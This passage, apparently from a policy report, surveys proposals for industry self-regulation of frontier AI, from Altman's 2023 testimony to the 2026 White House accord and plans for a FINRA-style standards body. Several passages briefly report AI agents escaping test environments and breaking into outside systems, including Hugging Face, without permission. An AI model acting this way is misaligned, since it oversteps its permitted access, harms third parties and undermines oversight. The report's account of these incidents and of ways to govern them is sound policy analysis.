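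2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
3. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

Altman also agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred to leave the job to existing regulators. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licences were for much more powerful future systems and the models of 2023 did not need them.

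Stigler expected established companies to ask the state to control entry to their industries. A licence does this, and OpenAI would have been among the first to qualify for one. Critics still object that the rules OpenAI and Anthropic support would favour the two companies over smaller competitors. But Altman asked for a public agency with power over his own company, far more than most of the industries in the earlier cases proposed.

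Two years later he took a different position. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the government's standards institute, NIST, needed to set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He still supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

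The two positions can be reconciled, since in 2023 he had wanted licences only for future systems. But the threat of regulation had also faded. In 2023 senators from both parties were talking about a new agency. In 2025 the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove barriers to AI, and the new president had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI. In the invented example of ten firms, the firms likewise lose their reason to pay for a safeguard when the threat fades.

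By September 2026 the Trump administration had conducted a limited review of OpenAI's Astra model before its release, under a voluntary framework that may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said of the review, "But we of course did it." He expected such reviews to matter more as models improved, and said that in 2023 he had thought Congress would act. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what the officials check. Companies can also decline the review, whereas the agency Altman described in 2023 could have taken away their licences.

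### The White House commitments

Two months after the 2023 hearing, President Biden invited Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce a set of voluntary promises. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as the White House announced. The eight commitments were to:

- test models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both staff and outside experts ("red-teaming")
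- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help users recognise AI-made sound and images, for example with watermarks
- publish reports on what models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
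- use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than the company's best existing model. They did not cover a cheaper, slightly weaker model, even if many more people used it. According to the document, companies intended to keep the promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

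That clause made the commitments a stopgap. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) said the government would issue an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. The order, which Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress has not passed a law on the same issues.

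Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that revoking the order did not cancel the companies' promises. By their own terms, the promises should still apply. But the administration that obtained them had never set up a way to monitor them, and the next administration had no reason to defend its predecessor's project. The companies made new voluntary promises to President Trump in September 2026.

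### The Frontier Model Forum

One of the White House commitments was to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI developers. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At the end of that year the Forum had six members, and xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were not among them.

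The Forum has a small staff under Chris Meserole, formerly of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In October 2023 it announced an AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research, with more than $10 million from its members and several philanthropists. The Forum also publishes technical reports on how to test models and write safety policies. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them and worrying new abilities.

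This sharing helps members directly, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. The counter-terrorism forum's database of banned videos has survived for the same reason. Companies have less reason to share news that would embarrass them, and outsiders cannot check how much they hold back.

The Forum cannot inspect a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Cloud providers, insurers and large customers do not require developers to belong to it, so a member that left would lose little beyond the information it received. Antitrust law would also make it risky for members to agree to block a competitor's model.

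### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held a summit on AI in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati companies as well as American ones. They also included xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, how the company would measure that risk and what it would do as a model approached the limit. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the limit.

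This was more specific than anything in the White House text and had a deadline, but each company set its own limits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025, all of them among the 20 signatories. xAI brought a draft to the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months and published it in August.

In March 2025 Google released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and published a safety report only weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google, which had labelled the release experimental, said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

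A company can also change its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly. The clause reflects the same competitive pressure faced by gene synthesis companies that screen their orders. Under it, the least careful developer could lower the standard for others.

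American and European law have since adopted the idea of a published framework. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The companies still largely choose their own limits, but a state official can now sue them for ignoring those limits.

### How well companies kept their promises

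Wang and colleagues used the wording of the White House commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company described its security practices, had a programme to detect insider threats and gave access only to staff who needed it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

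The average company scored 53%:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also a way to advertise them.

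Companies scored highest, 92% on average, on marking AI-made sound and images. That average is misleading because companies that made no such models received full scores. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still the best result. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the coalition that grew out of conversations at the Partnership on AI. An industry group may therefore have helped companies keep a promise that mostly required a shared technical standard.

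The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the sixth commitment, on public reporting, and a company might keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Such caution only partly explains the missing evidence, since at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators. Some scores are also low because several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the first seven companies had 17.

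In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety charities, even though encryption on its services makes abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than every non-member, averaging 74% against about 40%. This does not show that membership improved their conduct, because the members are large developers that the commitments suited best, and most had safety teams before they signed.

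In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, published a broader safety assessment in which a panel of experts graded seven companies. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade, and no company did better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The grades depend more on the experts' judgement than Wang's yes-or-no scores do, and they do not test whether companies kept particular promises. But both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI near the top and found that companies fell well short on some of the most serious risks.

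### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. All must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group.

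The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Around a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups took part, and the experts published three drafts for comment. AI developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. Unlike the chemical companies in Canada, whose codes outsiders had also shaped, the AI companies did not have the final say.

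The Commission published the finished code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models and requires a safety framework much like the one companies had promised in Seoul. Developers must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also normally bring in outside evaluators. The Commission and a board of national officials then approved the code as a suitable way to comply with the Act, as the Partnership on AI noted in its account of the drafting.

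Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the 26 companies on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act have applied to signatories and non-signatories alike since 2 August 2025. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, and the Commission mainly checks whether it is following the code. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

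For the first year the Commission could not impose fines, and it promised to treat signatories that were still putting the code into practice as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

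As with the EU's disinformation code, the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the law itself. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. A company can withdraw from the code, but it can avoid the Act only by keeping its models off the European market. Models already on sale there before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

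## The 2026 plans for a frontier AI standards body

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a risky AI model or withdraw it from the market. The United States has no public body with that power, and during 2026 companies and officials proposed several ways to fill the gap. In July the leading plans still put the new body under federal supervision. By the end of September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without government oversight, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

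### Export controls and the first proposals

In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put forward a framework for governing frontier AI. Google favoured an industry-funded body called FARO. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a government regulator like the one for aviation, which must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers.

The government was meanwhile intervening without settled rules. That month it imposed export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials also asked OpenAI to alter its newest Sol model substantially before launch, and it did so. Anthropic and OpenAI each considered the government's demands out of proportion to the safety problems that officials had found, according to a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal carried in July.

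In most of the older cases, companies feared a possible law. These two companies had already lost some control over when and to whom they could sell a finished product. A regulator with known tests and a fixed timetable could have helped them even if the tests were hard to pass.

### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for an American standards body modelled on FINRA. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, was "probably only a few short years away" (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

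Developers would submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the federal government would oversee the standards body. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If models became too dangerous, it could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

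Hassabis wanted the industry to supply most of the funding. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the body would need the money to hire first-rate engineers and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing uses. FINRA raises its money in the same way.

Taking part would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. The companies could begin the voluntary stage on their own, but the mandatory stage would almost certainly need an act of Congress, which can take years. NERC, the electricity industry's council, waited six years for Congress to make its standards mandatory.

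Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who rarely agree. Its later stage would impose something close to the vetting requirement that Altman called "disastrous" in 2025. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have preferred an industry-funded body to the improvised controls of June.

### The Treasury's plan

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar one. The plan would create an independent regulator that would vet AI models for safety and report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Trump had not yet seen it.

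The officials were trying to satisfy two industries. Wall Street firms worried about AI systems that could break into their computers, and AI companies wanted consistent treatment. Both would help set the standards. Competition from China added some urgency, because the company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, criticized America for "tying itself in knots" with ideas such as government approval of models.

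Bloomberg's sources left open how the regulator would assess models, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. The SEC's role was the oddest part, because the SEC supervises FINRA under the authority Congress gave it over the securities business, and in July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public. The sources also described the new regulator as an agency, although FINRA is a private corporation. The difference would have mattered in court, where brokers have spent years arguing over whether FINRA is an agency or a private corporation.

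### The draft order stalls

The White House drafted an executive order, which then stalled. Stan reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, 李 instead attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both accounts may be right, since objections from two of the country's most valuable companies would make officials cautious.

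Even if Trump had signed the order, it would probably not have created a FINRA for AI. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but generally needs authority from Congress to impose new duties on private companies. Brokers have to join FINRA because Congress required it in 1983.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for federal supervision, but the White House then told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further. In the older cases, by contrast, officials usually threatened to act if an industry did not regulate itself.

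### Alarm in September

According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei called for companies to slow down and to coordinate on testing and auditing. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the slowdown.

Public alarm was growing at the same time. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, a former DeepMind researcher, gave a similar warning days later. In a joint statement on 22 September, the EU and 21 governments called for international supervision of frontier AI. The next day, Altman promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

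The president dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes". Alarm about an industry and the threat of a law against it usually rise together, as they did for film studios and games publishers. But in September 2026 there was little threat of a federal law, even though alarm about AI was high.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would set up their own standards body "without government oversight". They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

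The report relied on people familiar with the plans. According to 李's summary, the Authority would:

- support testing of models by outside organisations before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- decide who is qualified to audit a model or a laboratory.

The third task addresses a weakness in the promises of 2023 and 2024, which let each company decide what counted as keeping them. A common standard would make it easier to settle disputes like the one over Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided someone has the authority to settle them.

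The fourth task could be the most important if others come to rely on it. An insurer or government department could require an audit by an approved auditor without having to judge auditors itself. The Authority would then influence companies that never joined it. But no insurer or government department has yet announced such a requirement.

**Leadership.** The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan to be chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he advised the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. The working group also discussed several other people for the top posts:

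- Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an investor.

The group considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. Barnes founded the model-testing nonprofit METR, and Christiano advises the government's AI testing centre. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which would have tied him to one of the companies under review. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

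Most of these candidates come from outside the three companies, which could give the Authority some independence, but the companies are choosing them. FINRA needs SEC approval to change its rules, but the Authority has no government supervisor, so its founders could later rewrite whatever protections they give it.

Stan notes that the companies have not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have. Unlike FINRA, it would have no law behind it. It could write penalties into a contract with its members, as the British press regulator IPSO does, but these would not apply to a company that refused to sign.

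The working group has not settled who can join or which models count as "frontier". The Authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need an assessment. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round, though they could be included later if one of their models became capable enough. The founders would therefore decide whether their competitors face the same scrutiny. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

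The group was also debating whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work. Some members of the group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex models and want to add more tests to its programme. Nobody has decided how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

If the Authority does no testing, it will resemble the Frontier Model Forum, which already publishes advice on how to test models. Rules for auditors and incident reports would still be new, but the Authority would depend on other organisations to check whether its members followed them.

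### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, and six of them signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order of the same day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories:

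- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Greg Brockman for OpenAI
- Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems or entering them in unintended ways.
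2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The part about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents.

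Publicly traded American companies already have the same four layers for their accounts: financial controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. Since the Enron scandal, a public regulator has also inspected the outside auditors, but the accord has no equivalent regulator.

The four layers also apply to procedures, and they do not set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI promised at Seoul in 2024 to choose such a limit and keep to it, but the accord did not include that promise.

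The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which overlaps with the job planned for the Standards Authority. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, but the companies accepted them without waiting for legislation.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Officials announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Axios summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

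Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the accord after opposing the draft order. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". Their signatures brought in two companies that the Standards Authority might not reach, but they also suggest that the accord requires little.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although both signed the White House commitments of 2023 and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Most AI developers rent computing power, and the two companies run two of the world's largest cloud computing businesses, so they could restrict access to it. Google also rents out computing power, and Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use, but the accord doesn't call for Google or Nvidia to refuse customers that ignore the four layers.

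In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the document as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates. In early October Trump assigned the follow-up to a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, during Trump's first term.

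Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company should have | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | December 2026 |
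| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | January 2027 |

The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, and no date is set for the auditors to finish. The wording is weakest on board reviews, where each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

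The auditors must also be in place a month before the companies need any minimum standards, so they may start work with nothing agreed to audit against. Each company's standards are internal, so there could be six different sets. The Standards Authority is supposed to decide who is fit to audit an AI developer, but its founders did not expect to open it before the end of the year. So for the first round, each company will probably choose its own auditor by its own criteria, as fisheries do under the Marine Stewardship Council.

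Still, the dates make the accord easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, which had no deadlines and no one to monitor compliance. By February 2027 journalists will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and whom it chose.

A company that breaks its promises may also face legal consequences outside the accord. The FTC can act against a company that misleads the public about its own conduct, as it did against the privacy-seal company TRUSTe. Duball points out that Trump left the FTC out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. But Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made the FTC's chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force. California could sue under its 2026 law if a company wrote the accord's promises into the safety framework it must publish and then ignored them.

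Britain has chosen a similarly light approach. In October the government's AI Security Institute said it would help developers work out best practice that could later feed into formal standards, but did not want to impose requirements (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). It also warned that risks were appearing earlier, while companies were still developing a model.

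### Pressure for a law

Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes. In September, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that advances in AI had made an earlier House task force's legislative ideas obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". State legislatures worked mostly on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions about people.

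By November and December the pressure had grown again, with new proposals in California and a revised version of a bill called the FRONTIER Act from its supporters. Amodei, who had signed the accord five or six weeks before, outlined legislation in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and to let the government block risky training.

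Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Hassabis's plan would not cover this use, because its tests happen before a public release, and a company can use a model internally for months and never release it. If the main danger comes from AI systems that help design more powerful ones, a test before release may come too late. The British institute has also warned about risks during development.

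Amodei's position also shows that a company can support several of these plans at once. Anthropic helped plan the Standards Authority, signed the accord and asked for a law that would go much further than either. Its request resembles that of the DNA companies that screened their orders and then wanted every competitor to do so.

### A stock exchange's rules

One proposal came from outside the AI industry. On 1 December the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange for companies that want patient investors, announced that it had filed AI safety standards with the SEC. Companies would have to undergo an independent examination every year and report publicly on their AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

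An American stock exchange is a supervised SRO, so the filing goes through the same SEC review as a FINRA rule, and the SEC might not decide until the summer of 2027. If it approves the rules, a federal agency will have legal power over the body that applies them, which is not the case for the Standards Authority or the accord.

The rules, however, would apply only to companies that list their shares on that exchange. An AI developer that disliked them could instead list on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, which are far larger. Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI had considered it. The rules would have much more effect if one of the big exchanges copied them or large investors insisted on them.

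### The plans side by side

The table covers the plans from July onwards. "Undecided" means the people behind a plan had not settled the point when they or their sources last described it.

| Plan | What it would make compulsory | Who pays | Who appoints or runs it | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body, July | Tests before release, after a voluntary period | Mostly the industry | Independent experts, under federal oversight | The developer at first; the body could coordinate a slowdown |
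| Treasury plan, July | Undecided | Undecided | A regulator that reports to the SEC | Undecided |
| Standards Authority, September | Nothing by law | Probably its member companies | Leaders chosen by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | The developer; the body's powers are undecided |
| White House accord, September | Nothing by law | Each company pays its own auditor | Each company | The developer |
| Amodei's outline, November | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside companies | For Congress to decide | For Congress to decide | The government, which could block risky training |
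| Long-Term Stock Exchange rules, December | Yearly examinations and public reports by listed companies | Probably the listed companies | The exchange, under the SEC | The developer |

Only Amodei's outline clearly gives somebody other than the developer the power to stop a dangerous model, and it was the furthest from taking effect. The two plans companies had begun to carry out, the accord and the Standards Authority, both leave that decision with the developer. In June the government had shown that it could use export controls to keep a finished model from many of its users. It still had that power in December, but the controls were designed to keep technology from foreigners and gave companies no standard to meet.

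## Whether an industry-run body would work for frontier AI

An industry-run body for frontier AI set up in the United States in December 2026 would start without a statute or a gatekeeper, the two things that did most to make the older bodies' rules binding. Congress could pass a statute, and several kinds of company could act as gatekeepers.

### The threat of law

In Europe the threat of regulation has already become law, since the European Commission can fine an AI developer or take its model off the market. In the United States the threat can grow and fade within months. OpenAI published its plan for federal rules on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). That week Altman met congressional leaders, and Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft bill called the Great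 American AI Act. By September the prospect of a federal law had faded.

State laws could maintain the threat of government regulation. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then rewrote it in 2026 and added separate rules for conversational AI, as the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). A national company has to follow each change, so it has a reason to want one federal rule. Thomas sees a bargain here, because the industry cannot get Congress to override state laws without the votes of people who want stricter safety rules, and those people cannot pass binding rules if the industry blocks them. But if Congress overrode the state laws in return for a body that stayed voluntary, it would remove most of the remaining threat of regulation in the United States.

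Even a lasting threat would be weaker than the one stockbrokers faced. The SEC had a staff and a standing duty to watch brokers, while CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, belongs to a standards agency that does not regulate anyone.

### Suppliers, insurers and buyers

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few developers can do it without a cloud provider, and almost none without advanced chips. A supplier could therefore refuse to serve a developer that broke an industry body's rules. But Google rents out computers and also trains its own models, Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia would lose sales by refusing. A cloud provider that cut off a competitor of its own AI business would also risk an antitrust case like the one that forced Hollywood's studios to give up their cinemas.

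Insurance made membership of INPO binding, but AI developers have no common insurer, and no federal law requires them to buy cover. Thomas also doubts that insurers could cover the worst accidents. Private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, while a single airliner is covered for $750 million to $2 billion. A developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway has little reason to buy more.

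Insurers might still stop careless practices. According to Thomas, cyber insurers have recently reduced their customers' risks after decades of failure, mostly by requiring familiar precautions such as a second login step and prompt software updates. The same pressure could help protect model weights, where companies scored worst on their White House commitments.

The president could order the federal government, without Congress, not to buy from developers that ignore the body's standards, but the next president could cancel the order. In 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the rule on buying synthetic DNA shortly after it took effect. A developer that earns most of its money elsewhere could also give up federal contracts. A large stock exchange could demand safety audits from the developers it lists, but only a small exchange has proposed this. In early December 2026 no major supplier,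 insurer, exchange or government buyer required developers to obey an industry body.

### A dozen firms and one reputation

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen. AI developers already face some consequences of each other's accidents. After Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reported that their models had broken into other systems, Google, Nvidia and xAI were asked for the same safeguards under the White House accord.

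But AI developers also compete for customers, as accounting firms did. Thomas writes that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models because it saw no sense in acting alone if "competitors are blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut its testing time under the same pressure.

Having few members does not by itself stop free riding. In the invented example of ten firms, a body that costs 15 lowers the chance of a law costing 100 from 40% to 10%. With only four equal firms, each would pay 3.75, and each exit would raise the chance of the law by 7.5 percentage points. A firm that left would bear a quarter of the extra expected cost, about 1.9, so it would still gain by leaving. With *n* equal firms, leaving saves 15/*n* and costs 30/*n*², so a firm gains by leaving whenever *n* is greater than 2.

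One advantage of a small group of famous companies is that everyone notices who stays out. If a single refusal brought back the full threat of the law, a firm in the group of four would save 3.75 by leaving but lose 7.5, so it would stay. So far refusal has not had that effect. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, and no official has publicly threatened them for it.

### Audits and money

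Under the White House accord, each company will choose and pay its own outside auditor. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

A financial auditor can check a company's cash against its bank's records, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check that a model is safe. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by three policy experts, including former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the government's standards agency, gives several reasons. Models soon reach the top of the scale on existing tests, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when a developer changes the model.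 Outside testers also get access only when a company agrees, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Under those terms, even a competent and honest auditor could miss whatever the company chose not to show.

In the 2026 plans that specify funding, most of the money comes from companies. The three experts compare this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would let only neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while companies would pay for shared testing equipment. The Standards Authority could do this without a law if it found willing donors. The Partnership on AI already gets almost half its revenue from philanthropies.

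### Thomas's design

The most detailed plan for a stronger body is in Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. It depends on an act of Congress, and its main parts are these:

- Every American developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations must join. A government supervisor controls this threshold, can add companies that evade it, and should eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.
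- Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. Companies elect the industry governors together, so a company has no seat of its own.
- New independent governors need a majority among both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. The supervisor can veto them, but only the board can remove them.
- Rules take effect only after the supervisor approves them. It can also demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's answer is inadequate.
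- Examiners check a model from the choice of training data onwards, including models that a developer uses only internally. A developer can appeal to the board, the supervisor and then a federal court.
- A levy on sellers of computing power pays for everything.

The supervisor would grow out of CAISI and combine FERC's power to order a rule with the SEC's power to rewrite one. Thomas expects the industry to write good rules promptly if it knows the supervisor will otherwise write them.

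Because the levy would be compulsory, companies could not stop an investigation by withholding money, as the accounting firms did. Its rate could be low. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. If Americans spent a hypothetical $300 billion a year on computing, a 0.1% levy would raise $300 million, enough to pay 200 engineers and leave $100 million for everything else.

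### Capture

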